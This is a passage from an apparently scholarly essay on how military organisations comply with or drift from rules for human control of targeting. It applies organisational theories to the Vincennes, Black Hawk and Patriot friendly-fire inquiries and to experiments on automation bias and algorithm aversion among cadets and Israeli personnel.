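If *x* works 80 per cent of the time and *y* 60 per cent, the share of choices that go to *x* is 0.4 / 0.6, or two thirds. An analyst who learned in this way which of two methods to use for confirming a target would keep using the worse one a third of the time. Someone who watched for only one night could easily misjudge which method the analyst usually uses.

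Bendor and Hammond also argued that organisations can do better than their members. If each of *n* independent teams succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if three independent reviewers each catch 30 per cent of wrongly labelled buildings, together they would catch about 66 per cent. But the gain depends on their independence, and three people who read the same label on the same slide may all miss the same error.

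Allison has a partial defence against Bendor and Hammond's criticism, because he had called his propositions tendencies that hold "more or less". Bendor and Hammond said that their examples showed what rules could produce, not what agencies actually do. Their criticism does not challenge the idea that routines supply the options, but it does rule out treating "tomorrow will look like today" as a law.

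### Interests and appearances

Allison's model explains why staff might be unable to carry out an unfamiliar order better than it explains why they would resist one they could carry out. Morton Halperin, a former Pentagon official, addressed such resistance in *Bureaucratic Politics and Foreign Policy* (1974). He assumed that career officials come to see the health of their own organisation as vital to national security. They defend its budget, autonomy and morale, and above all its "essence", the dominant group's view of what its missions should be. When an order threatens these, officials may delay, ask for a new decision, or follow the order's wording but ignore its purpose.

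Barry Posen used organisational interests to explain military doctrine in *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), a study of France, Britain and Germany between the world wars. He argued that armed forces tend to prefer the offensive because the attacker can fight by its own plan and SOPs, while the defender has to react. Offensive doctrines also help justify larger budgets and more independence from civilians. Posen thought civilian leaders can override these interests when they fear defeat, as British ministers did in the late 1930s when they pressed for fighters while the air force's leaders favoured bombers.

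On this view, a unit's compliance with a human-control policy should depend on what the unit stands to gain or lose. A targeting cell known for its output would quickly adopt software that finds targets but delay adopting software that counts its mistakes. A cell known for catching errors would do the opposite.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave a different reason why work departs from formal rules. They argued that organisations adopt many rules because regulators, funders and the public expect them. Following every such rule would disrupt the work, but an organisation that dropped them would lose legitimacy. So organisations keep the rules and separate them from the work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Managers avoid close inspection, and everyone assumes in good faith that colleagues are doing their jobs. Schools, one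 of their examples, can check teachers' certificates carefully but rarely look at what happens in the classroom.

A decoupled headquarters would have a named approver for every target, training certificates for every operator and a checkbox to record human review, but no figures on how often reviewers catch a wrong label. After public criticism, it would add another signature without changing the time spent on each target. Of the theories in this section, decoupling most directly predicts nominal compliance, and it does not require anyone in the headquarters to act cynically.

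### How a departure becomes normal

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) examines how NASA came to launch a space shuttle with a known weakness in its booster rockets. Engineers had found damage to the rubber seals that the design had not allowed for, reported it, analysed it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. When they found more damage after further flights, they went through the same steps, now comparing it with damage they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

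Vaughan found that the engineers and managers had largely followed NASA's rules. The deviance was in how the seals performed, and people with the authority to accept that risk had accepted it. Her theory therefore does not, by itself, predict that people will break rules. In a targeting cell, analysts might notice that the software mislabels farm lorries at dusk, discuss it and accept an error rate of 5 per cent. If the rate then rose to 7 per cent, they would compare it with 5 and find it tolerable. An investigator would find properly recorded decisions, each of which looked reasonable compared with the one before.

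Scott Snook's "practical drift" is a theory of departures from written procedure. He developed it in *Friendly Fire* (2000) from the 1994 shootdown of two American Black Hawk helicopters by American fighters. The drift goes through these steps:

1. Planners write rules for the whole operation. They assume that every unit depends closely on every other, so the rules are strict.
2. On most days the units hardly affect one another, and the rules seem excessive.
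3. Each unit adapts the rules to its own task. The local version works, and newcomers learn it as the normal way.
4. An unusual event makes the units depend on one another again. Each acts as if the others still followed the original rules, and the operation fails.

Leaders often respond to the failure with stricter rules, which can start the drift again.

In the warehouse example, the analysts might stop checking the imagery for civilians because they expect the lawyer to do it, and the lawyer might skip the imagery, assuming the analysts have already checked it. Both shortcuts save time and do no visible harm for months, as long as the other evidence happens to be good. If the software then puts a block of flats in the queue, nobody checks the imagery for civilians. Unlike Vaughan's engineers, the analysts and the lawyer have departed from their written procedures, so this would be an override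 if they did so regularly.

### Detection and penalty

Peter Feaver, a political scientist, treats civilian leaders as employers and the military as their agent in *Armed Servants* (2003). The agent may want something different from its employers and knows more than they do about its own work. It can "work", by doing what the civilians want in the way they want it, or "shirk". In simplified form, the agent complies when

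*p* × *S* > *g*

where *p* is the chance of detection, *S* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from departing. An agent who wants the same thing as the employer gains nothing from departing, so complies even without monitoring.

Feaver wrote about relations between civilian leaders and the armed forces, but his inequality also applies to an analyst and a supervisor. Suppose a proper imagery check takes ten minutes, and the penalty for skipping it is extra duty worth 500 minutes. If the software reports files without a ticked box and the supervisor acts on one in five of them, the expected penalty for leaving the box blank is 100 minutes, so the analyst ticks it. But if supervisors detect only one in a hundred false ticks, the expected penalty for ticking without looking is five minutes, less than the ten it saves. The analyst then skips the check, and the log shows compliance. If supervisors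 planted known errors and raised detection to one in twenty, the expected penalty would be 25 minutes, and the analyst would be better off doing the check.

This explanation is weak because it assumes that people weigh consequences in this way. Staff who don't know that their shortcut breaks a rule, as in the later stages of the drift Snook describes, can't take the penalty into account.

### What automation needs from institutions

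In all these theories, routine is something an order has to overcome. Jon Lindsay argues in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023) that automation itself depends on routine and other institutions. He reasons that machine learning makes prediction easier, and he uses "prediction" broadly to mean filling in missing information, such as what a blurred shape in an image is. A decision also needs data and judgement, and both become more valuable as prediction gets easier. By judgement he means ranking outcomes by how much one wants them. Software might estimate that a warehouse holds ammunition, but someone would still have to decide whether destroying it is worth the danger to the people next door.

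Institutions make data usable through shared formats, access rules and maintenance, and they give organisations settled ways to resolve disagreements about what they want. Commercial AI has done well where companies could put these arrangements in place, as ride-sharing firms did with standard maps and millions of past trips. In Lindsay's view, war weakens these institutions because enemies deceive, each campaign differs from the last, and services and political factions disagree about aims and legitimate targets.

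Lindsay expects armed forces that adopt AI to build more procedure around it, and to use it most in settings that are already orderly, such as logistics, administration and intelligence. He warns that this may create more administrative complexity than anyone can manage. For targeting, this suggests that staff would have to agree on what "military vehicle" means before they could combine two units' records. If commanders cannot agree on how much risk to civilians is acceptable, a technician may have to settle the question by setting a threshold.

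He also recalls why the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an advisory panel on the Reagan administration's missile-defence programme. Parnas argued that military software becomes reliable only through repairs in the field, and mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks in Vietnam. Some departures from the original design therefore make a system work, and a rule banning them all could make the software less safe.

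Parts of Lindsay's argument are dated. He uses a list of conditions that favour machine learning, one of which is that the task needs no long chain of reasoning. Newer models are much better at tasks that do need one, but that progress does not settle which harms a commander should accept.

### Observations that would tell the theories apart

A fair complaint is that "routine" can explain any outcome. Allison can attribute unchanged behaviour to routine and changed behaviour to learning forced by a crisis. Bendor and Hammond ask whether anyone could have predicted which rule an organisation would apply, a harder test than finding a rule that fits afterwards. In *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, a review of the 1999 edition of Allison's book, Bernstein contends that the revision left some of the book's conceptual problems unresolved.

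The complaint is much weaker if researchers record the routine before a new order takes effect and say in advance what would count against each theory. They could record how long reviews take, how many targets reviewers reject and how many planted errors reviewers catch.

| Theory | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Allison | Staff answer a new order with the nearest thing they already do, and change once they have rehearsed something else | Staff take up an unfamiliar kind of review within days, without training |
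| Halperin and Posen | Units with the same training comply differently, according to what each stands to lose | Units with opposite interests depart from the rule in the same way |
| Meyer and Rowan | After criticism, signatures and certificates multiply while reviewers catch no more errors | Managers seek out embarrassing tests and change the work because of them |
| Vaughan | Minutes show staff accepting slightly worse performance each time | Staff hid the problem, or standards fell all at once |
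| Snook | Each section takes shortcuts but believes the others follow the written rule | Sections knew about one another's shortcuts from the start |
| Feaver | Careful checking rises with detection and penalties, and falls when they end | Checking stays the same when detection and penalties change |
| Lindsay | The same software does worse where records don't match or commanders disagree about aims | It does equally well in both settings |

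Several of these theories could be true of one headquarters. Officers who gain from higher output might start a shortcut, and drift might keep it going after they leave. A trial across similar units could still separate some of the causes. One group would get planted errors with real penalties for missing them, another would rehearse a new way of checking, and a third would only receive a stricter written rule. If checking improved only in the first group, that would favour Feaver. If it improved only in the second, the staff probably hadn't known how to carry out the order, as Allison would expect. If the third group began completing its forms but missed as many wrong labels as before, Meyer and Rowan would have the better explanation.

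## Histories and inquiries from before machine learning

Few armed forces let researchers measure a routine before and after a new order, so the closest substitute is records from archives and accident inquiries. Four American cases have enough records to compare a written rule with what people did: the nuclear war plans, and three episodes in which American forces shot down aircraft by mistake. None involved machine learning, but in each case the people deciding relied on information that other staff or machines had prepared.

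### Nuclear war plans and presidential guidance

In 1960 a planning staff at the headquarters of Strategic Air Command in Omaha drew up the first Single Integrated Operational Plan (SIOP), which combined Air Force bombers and missiles with Navy submarines in one attack. President Eisenhower approved it. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, explained it to President Kennedy in September 1961, and the political scientist Scott Sagan published the text of the briefing in 1987. Lemnitzer said that the planners had designed the attack to be carried out as a whole, and that leaving out any category of target would make it less effective.

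Political leaders then repeatedly asked for more limited options. Robert McNamara had the plan revised in the early 1960s so that a president could hold back attacks on cities. In National Security Decision Memorandum 242, signed in January 1974, Richard Nixon called for limited options that would show an enemy both determination and restraint. Jimmy Carter asked for further flexibility in Presidential Directive 59 in 1980.

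The planners' routine had the opposite effect. They listed targets, set a required probability of destroying each one, and added weapons until the calculated probability met the requirement. If one weapon has a 70 per cent chance of destroying a target, two independent weapons have a 91 per cent chance (1 − 0.3²) and three have a 97 per cent chance. Raising the requirement from 90 to 95 per cent therefore adds a third weapon to every such target. No president chose the planners' method of counting damage. Lynn Eden showed in *Whole World on Fire* (2004) that it included blast but left out fire, so the planners assigned more weapons than they needed for the destruction they wanted.

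For decades the military kept the detailed nuclear war plan to itself, so hardly any civilian could compare it with the guidance. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Franklin Miller, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, led a review that made the comparison. According to Fred Kaplan's history *The Bomb* (2020), Miller's team found that options with the word "limited" in their names would still have launched large numbers of warheads. Soviet commanders watching their radars could hardly have recognised such an attack as limited. The team also found that the full plan aimed 689 weapons at Moscow and its surroundings.

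The planners replied, with some justification, that the guidance was vague. Nixon's memorandum describes what a limited option should communicate but sets no maximum size for one. It also requires planners to be able to destroy the resources the enemy would need to recover as a major power, which would take a very large attack. An officer in Omaha could produce a plan with several options, call some of them limited, and claim to have met every requirement in the memorandum.

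The all-or-nothing plan of 1960 was authorised, since Eisenhower approved it. After 1974, the planners' limited options are best described as nominal compliance, because an attack with hundreds of warheads defeated the purpose of a limited option. The number of weapons aimed at Moscow is best described as a gap, because nobody had told the planners how many to use. If the planners kept the options large because their methods and command were built for large attacks, the nominal compliance would count as an override. But much of the plan remains secret, and the account of what it contained comes largely from the reformers who changed it.

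### The Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis combat system combined radar, computers and displays, and recorded most of the data it received on tape. In the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty used the tapes to compare the system's data with the crew's reports, in places second by second.

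The rules of engagement required a ship to positively identify an aircraft before declaring it hostile and firing on it, unless the aircraft committed a hostile act or showed hostile intent. Other orders weakened that protection. A directive in force in the Gulf required ships to label every track that originated in Iran "unknown assumed enemy". Supplementary guidance warned that the most serious threat was a suicide attack, probably by a craft that behaved normally until the last moment, so even behaving like an ordinary airliner could not clear an aircraft. The guidance also stated, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack." An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark with missiles the year before.

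The airliner took off 27 minutes late from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that civilian and military aircraft shared, while Vincennes was in a gun battle with Iranian speedboats. An operator labeled the new track "assumed enemy", as the directive required. Another operator, who handled identification, then saw a military transponder code, Mode II 1100, which the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The code appeared on a separate indicator that received signals from one area at a time. He had selected the airliner on his screen but left the indicator's reception area over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds, so the signal probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced a possible F-14, and another crew member put that tag on the large display.

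| | Recorded by Aegis | Reported or later recalled by crew |
|---|---|---|
| Transponder | Mode III code 6760 throughout, a mode that civilian and military aircraft both use | Mode II 1100, and a Mode III code of 6675 |
| Altitude at 20 nautical miles | About 10,000 feet and climbing | One operator recalled a descent that began between 25 and 20 miles |
| Altitude at 15 miles | 11,000 feet | One air controller recalled 7,700 feet |
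| Altitude at missile launch, 10 miles | 12,950 feet and climbing | Several recalled between 6,000 and 8,000 feet |
| Speed near launch | About 385 knots | 445 knots |

Some of the crew had the right figures. The sailors who broadcast warnings to the aircraft read out altitudes of 7,000, then 9,000, then 10,000 feet, which closely matched the system's data. One officer jumped up and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand to acknowledge him. But the petty officer who coordinated tactical information was convinced that an F-14 was attacking, and he began to report a falling altitude whenever there was a break in the talk on the command circuit. A medical team that Fogarty consulted suggested "scenario fulfilment", meaning that under stress the man may have unconsciously fitted the data to the attack he expected.

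Rogers had meant to fire at 20 miles but held off, partly because the aircraft was emitting no radar signals. He was busy with the speedboats and relied on his chief air-defence adviser, who passed on the mistaken report that the aircraft was descending without looking at the readout in front of him. The adviser later testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". Rogers did not usually read his own console either. He had rearranged the control room posts for the Gulf, moving the adviser, an experienced officer, up beside him and leaving an inexperienced one to coordinate air defence. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, thought the change had removed a double check. Nobody could catch the mistake by glancing up at the large displays, because they could not show altitude in real time.

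#### Did Aegis identify an airliner?

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that Aegis "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and that the crew rejected this output. They use the case to illustrate algorithm aversion, rejecting a machine's advice more than its accuracy warrants. The inquiry does not support the claim. People entered both recorded labels, "unknown assumed enemy" and then F-14. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, wrote in his endorsement that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify the type of aircraft it tracked.

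The claim is right only in a weaker form, that the crew had correct measurements available but acted on wrong reports. The altitude, speed and code that Aegis recorded all fitted an airliner in a steady climb, and Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the system's data. This failure differs from rejecting a recommendation, because there was none. It began when an operator trusted a reading from a piece of electronic equipment without realising that it belonged to another aircraft, and it continued because officers trusted what a colleague told them.

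The source of the "descending" reports is still uncertain. In *The Fog of War*, Cox (2018), a director of the Navy's history office, blames a reused track number. Vincennes first labelled the airliner 4474, then adopted another ship's number for it, 4131, and 4474 passed to an American jet descending towards its carrier. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and received accurate information about the jet instead of the airliner. Fogarty believed that the data link between the ships had not mixed up the tracks, but Rogers could still have asked about the airliner by its old number. Fogarty's timeline shows a Vincennes operator calling up 4474 at 06:52, when its displayed speed was 448 knots, close to the speed crew members remembered. However, Crowe dated the reports of descent that reached Rogers to later, after 06:53:45. Fogarty suggested two simpler explanations, that the petty officer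 misread his screen or that listeners mistook a range for an altitude.

Fogarty found no negligent or culpable conduct. His superiors disagreed about how much the errors mattered. Crist thought the last report of a descent "may have been pivotal". Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and did not answer would have looked like a threat at any altitude.

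Under the four-part test, this was not an override. Rogers fired under the exception for hostile intent, with the agreement of his superior in the Gulf, and the crew had been ordered to use the "assumed enemy" label. That label shifted the burden of proof onto the aircraft, although the main rule put it on the ship. Crist later had the label corrected but did not suggest that the crew had been wrong to obey the order. Crowe recommended a formal procedure for designating targets and said that a senior air-defence officer should confirm any important report made just before firing, which suggests a gap in the procedures, with no firm requirement for such confirmation. The clearest breach was minor. Several operators had joined a voice circuit that the ship's battle doctrine reserved for a few coordinators, and the crowding made it hard to get information across.

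### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters in the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The helicopters carried American, British, French and Turkish officers and Kurdish civilians. An AWACS, a radar aircraft whose crew controlled traffic in the area, was overhead throughout. The details come from the Air Force's accident investigation and Snook's *Friendly Fire*.

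Written procedures should have kept the helicopters safe in several ways, and by 1994 helicopter operations had moved away from most of them:

- The airspace control order said that fighters with radar had to sweep the zone each day before other aircraft entered. The Black Hawks were already inside. Staff and crews had come to treat helicopter flights as exempt, but the fighter pilots' written schedule did not show this one.
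- The daily tasking order gave aircraft one transponder code for Turkey and another for Iraq. Helicopter crews used the Turkish code on both sides of the border, and nobody corrected them.
- Aircraft inside the zone were supposed to switch to the radio frequency of the controller responsible for it. Controllers habitually left helicopters on the frequency for traffic in transit, so the Black Hawk crews could not hear the fighters.

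When the lead F-15 pilot reported a radar contact, a controller on the AWACS told him the area was clear, although the AWACS crew had tracked the helicopters earlier. The pilot interrogated the contacts electronically and did not get the steady friendly reply he needed. He then made a fast pass and identified them as Hinds, a Soviet-built type that Iraq used. His wingman radioed that he could see two aircraft, and the leader took this as confirmation of his identification. Both pilots had fired within about eight minutes of the first radar contact.

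The Air Force board described a chain of errors: the pilots misidentified the helicopters, the AWACS crew failed to intervene, and the task force had never properly integrated Army helicopters into its air operations. Only one officer, from the AWACS crew, faced a court-martial, which acquitted him in 1995. Snook did not dispute these errors. He used practical drift to explain why trained people in every unit had found their own part of the arrangement normal.

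The transponder code and the radio frequency are the best examples of an override in these four cases. In both, a written rule was in force, people regularly departed from it, and the departure lasted as crews rotated in and out. Nobody produced an order authorising it. A breach, as defined here, does not require defiance, so it can include a crew that never received the instruction. Staff who keep distributing a rule to some users and not to others are also following a routine.

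The same conclusion does not hold for the other departures. If headquarters had exempted the helicopters from waiting for the morning sweep, as crews believed, their early entry was an authorised change that nobody had added to the document the fighter pilots used. The misidentification was a mistake on a single day. There is no evidence that F-15 pilots regularly fired after one fast look, so despite its consequences, it does not meet the requirement of regularity.

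### The Patriot batteries in 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that can shoot down aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its crews shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado in March, killing its crew of two, and an American F/A-18 in April. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* identifies the F/A-18's pilot as Lieutenant Nathan White. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* reports a third incident, in which a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter and the fighter's pilot bombed the system's radar.

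The batteries had no assigned role against aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Secretary of Defense, explained that the batteries' task was to stop ballistic missiles, and that they could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The system classified one of the friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile, so the crews' orders allowed them to shoot at both.

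The batteries' protocol and training made such a label hard to question. The Board found that the protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That made sense against a heavy missile attack, which leaves no time for discussion. In Iraq, however, the batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile. If each of about 60 Patriot units had observed every flight, they would have had nearly 2.5 million chances to mistake a friend for an enemy, and an error rate of one in a million would have produced two or three incidents. The actual number of chances was lower, but the Board also noted that at that volume even very rare failures can kill people.

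The other safeguards were weak too. Mode IV, the electronic system for recognising friendly aircraft, performed very poorly. Exercises had shown this many times, and the Board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Data links between Patriot, AWACS and Aegis did not give crews a shared picture of the sky, so a battery could be "very much alone". Its closest connection was to its own battalion headquarters, and even that link was sometimes weak.

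The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, summarised publicly in 2004, describes a decision in which these conditions combined. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were drawn from many weapons around the world and were much broader than the threat in Iraq required. The battery lacked its full communications, and the Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The person who decided to fire had little to go on except the system's label. The investigators thought that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

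Commanders changed the procedure after the Tornado was shot down, but White was still killed. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), crews kept their launchers on standby as a precaution. When a false missile track appeared on 2 April, an officer ordered the launchers to ready, apparently without intending them to fire yet. The system was still set to engage automatically, so it fired.

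The Board's summary does not show crews breaking any rule. They ran the system in the mode for which the Army had designed the procedure and training, so their reliance on automation was authorised. The rules of engagement left a gap because they allowed self-defence against anti-radiation missiles, but the software's broad criteria determined what counted as one. There was also no policy like Directive 3000.09 for the routine to override, because the department first issued that directive in 2012. The Board recommended more oversight and control by operators, with changes to the displays, software and training. This would let operators do more than follow the system's label, though it would take time that a real missile attack might not allow.

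### How much weight the inquiries can bear

An inquiry can establish the order of events and the text of the rules far better than a newspaper or memoir. The report that Vincennes sent that evening still described the aircraft as descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. Sailors on the nearby frigate USS Sides remembered it climbing, and the Vincennes tapes confirmed this. Fogarty traced one supervisor's memory of 7,800 feet to the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea. Sincere witnesses can agree with one another and still be wrong, which matters for any study of AI targeting that relies on interviews alone.

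The Aegis tapes recorded what many operators selected and pressed, but not the console actions of Rogers, his air-defence adviser or the officer running the surface battle. Nobody can tell from the tapes what these three, the most important people in the room, were looking at. An AI-DSS that logs an approval but not what was on the approver's screen would leave investigators with the same problem.

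Hindsight affects judgements about what the crew should have noticed. Once a reader knows that the aircraft was an airliner, its position in a civilian air corridor looks decisive, but Rogers had been told that an attacker might use one. People who judged correctly at the time are a useful check on hindsight. Some sailors on USS Sides recognised a scheduled flight, and the ship's captain considered the aircraft no threat. Cox says that the captain took it for an airliner but kept this to himself because he assumed that Vincennes had better information. In the Department of Defense record, the captain's reasons also include the aircraft's course relative to his own ship and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships, which suggests that he may not have settled the aircraft's identity. Unlike Rogers, he was not in a gun battle, and the aircraft was not heading for him.

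Inquiries also begin with disasters, so they provide little evidence of how often the same routine ended well. In the month before the Vincennes shootdown, American ships in the region issued 150 challenges to aircraft, only two of them to commercial flights. Nobody investigated whether crews had checked a colleague's altitude report on the other days. The four cases also do not include the opposite error, failing to fire in time. Stark's crew made that error in May 1987, and 37 sailors died. Reforms based on only one of these incidents would teach crews to wait after Vincennes or to shoot after Stark.

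The organisations under investigation have reputations to protect. Crist, whose command was responsible for operations in the Gulf, appointed Fogarty from his own staff to investigate. Time's *Blaming Men Not Machines* reported that Navy leaders had feared for weeks that the incident would damage Aegis, and that the leaked findings blamed the crew. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, the Pentagon released a 53-page version of his report in August 1988, which acknowledged mistakes. According to Cox, the censors had removed the fact that Vincennes was inside Iranian territorial waters, and Crowe had told the press that it was in international waters, which he later admitted was wrong. Crist had issued one officer an administrative censure. Crowe recommended dropping it, partly because publicity had made a private reprimand impossible, and the Department of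 Defense papers show that the Secretary agreed.

The other inquiries had similar limits. Congress's audit agency reviewed the Air Force's Black Hawk investigation in 1997 and found that it had left out officials' concerns about discipline among F-15 pilots. The Defense Science Board was more independent of the units it examined, but many of its briefings came from the Army's own missile-defence programme office and others from contractors, including Raytheon. The board also heard from the Air Force, the Army's inspector general and outside analysts. Its full report is classified, so readers of the public summary cannot check how the board weighed these sources.

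## Experiments on how people use machine advice about targets

Researchers can show the same target to hundreds of people and count how often advice changes their minds, whereas an accident inquiry starts from one disaster. In recent experiments, American, Israeli and Australian participants were less ready to defer to software than much of the legal and ethical writing on AI targeting assumes. However, participants mostly worked alone, on a few targets, under a procedure the researchers had chosen.

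### Measuring bias and aversion

In the basic design, a person looks at an image and decides whether it shows a friendly or an enemy aircraft. The researchers then give advice, which they attribute to a human analyst or an algorithm, and the person keeps or changes their answer. Sometimes the researchers deliberately give wrong advice.

Suppose an analyst judges 200 aircraft and gets 160 right at the first attempt. The machine's advice is right for a random half of the aircraft.

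| Advice | First answer | Aircraft | What the analyst does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 80 | Switches to the wrong answer 8 times |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | Keeps the wrong answer, which the advice confirms |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | Refuses the correction 10 times |
| Right | Right | 80 | Keeps the right answer, which the advice confirms |

The analyst switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8 of 80 possible cases, an automation bias rate of 10 per cent. The analyst also refused 10 of 20 correct suggestions to change a wrong answer, an algorithm aversion rate of 50 per cent. The analyst ended with 162 right answers, two more than without advice.

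These rates can depend heavily on the denominator. The 8 switches are 8 per cent of the cases with wrong advice but 4 per cent of all 200 cases. A researcher who counted every failure to switch after correct advice as aversion would get 90 cases, or 45 per cent of the total, even though the analyst already agreed with the advice in 80 of them.

These refusals are also hard to call aversion. Advice that is right half the time on a two-way question is no better than a coin toss, and an analyst who is right 80 per cent of the time should ignore it. Refusing it is a mistake only if judged by what the researchers told the analyst about its quality.

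### The nine-country survey and the West Point cadets

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) used this design with 9,000 adults, 1,000 each from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to it. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compared the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate their own competence. The finding for people with the most background is based more on reported familiarity and experience than on tested knowledge, because only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

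They defended the use of civilians by arguing that the personnel who identify aircraft are fairly junior and should not differ much from the public at this task. Kahn and colleagues tested that assumption in May 2025. They invited 529 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point, all enrolled in a compulsory international relations course, to take the survey, and 236 completed it for a small amount of course credit. They compared the cadets with the 702 people in the nine-country sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

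Participants identified aircraft as friendly or enemy by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail. They practised on five images without time pressure and learned whether each answer was right. They then completed ten timed rounds, five easier and five harder. They received no advice in some rounds, and in the others the adviser was an algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The main results concern the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against a printed guide.

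| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice (95% confidence interval) | 8.3% (4.4 to 12.1) | 18.2% (15.0 to 21.3) |
| "Rejected" correct AI advice, as a share of all these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second and third rows differ mainly because the estimate covers only rounds with wrong advice. It also adjusts for age, sex, practice score, background in AI, and trust in AI. On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice about half as often as the public. The cadets' interval is wide because it is based on about 20 mistakes.

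The figures for aversion are much harder to accept. The 516 rounds are close to the number expected if Kahn and colleagues had counted every easier round in which a cadet received AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 44 per cent is 519). The advice would have been correct in about half of these, so 229 "rejections" would mean that cadets refused correct advice nearly nine times in ten. Since cadets got 77 per cent of the practice images right, most of them had probably already given the correct answer and had nothing to change, like the 80 aircraft in the last row of the example. Kahn and colleagues concede that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer. Their conclusion that aversion was far more common than bias therefore has little support.

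The comparison with the public has other weaknesses. The public scored 52 per cent on the practice task, a two-way choice, which is barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. In the statistical model, practice scores did not explain the gap, but the public is still a poor stand-in for trained analysts. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The cadets were also all at one American academy and mostly men.

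No one assigned cadets to training at random, so they may have differed from the public before they arrived. The Defense One headline *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) therefore goes further than the evidence. Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Cadets switched their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser, in a single sentence, as extensively tested (8.5 per cent against 4.6). Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust, but they had made the advice right or wrong at random, so cadets could not use the description to judge whether a particular answer was correct. A headquarters that writes "this system has passed operational testing" into its SOP might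 change its analysts' approvals in the same way, whether or not the tests covered the kind of target they were assessing.

### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Two Israeli experiments came closer to real targeting conditions. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross replicated the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting. They tested the replica on 2,015 Israeli military personnel, who decided whether to approve strikes using information from either the system or human intelligence officers.

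Participants approved more strikes when the information came from people rather than machines, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. Shereshevsky reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that more detailed information eliminated the gap and that the team found no evidence of automation bias. The article's abstract is slightly more cautious, describing explanations as reducing aversion. Shereshevsky calls the experiment a single study with clear limitations. He gives the direction of the effects but not their size, and with about two thousand participants even a small gap can be statistically significant.

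Unlike the aircraft task, this experiment compared AI with "traditional" intelligence-based targeting, according to the University of Haifa, where Shereshevsky and Gross work. Such a comparison shows which source people prefer, but not whether they trust either one too much. Suppose only half of all proposed strikes were sound, and staff approved 80 per cent of the officers' proposals and 70 per cent of the software's. They would be more sceptical of the software but would still approve many strikes they should have refused.

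The result on explanations is open to a similar doubt. An explanation helps if it raises approval of sound recommendations more than of unsound ones. If it raises both equally, the gap between human and machine closes but bad strikes increase. The abstract describes more thoughtful evaluation, which would be the better outcome. But Kahn and colleagues, citing a review of earlier research, warn that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

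According to a reader's comment under Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), a blog post about the article, the explanations consisted of three pieces of source data for each strike. The commenter adds that men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful towards the adversary approved more strikes. If so, analysts looking at the same screen could make different decisions in the week after an attack on their own country. An SOP that required a second reviewer would offer little protection if both reviewers were equally angry.

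### Labels on a gun camera

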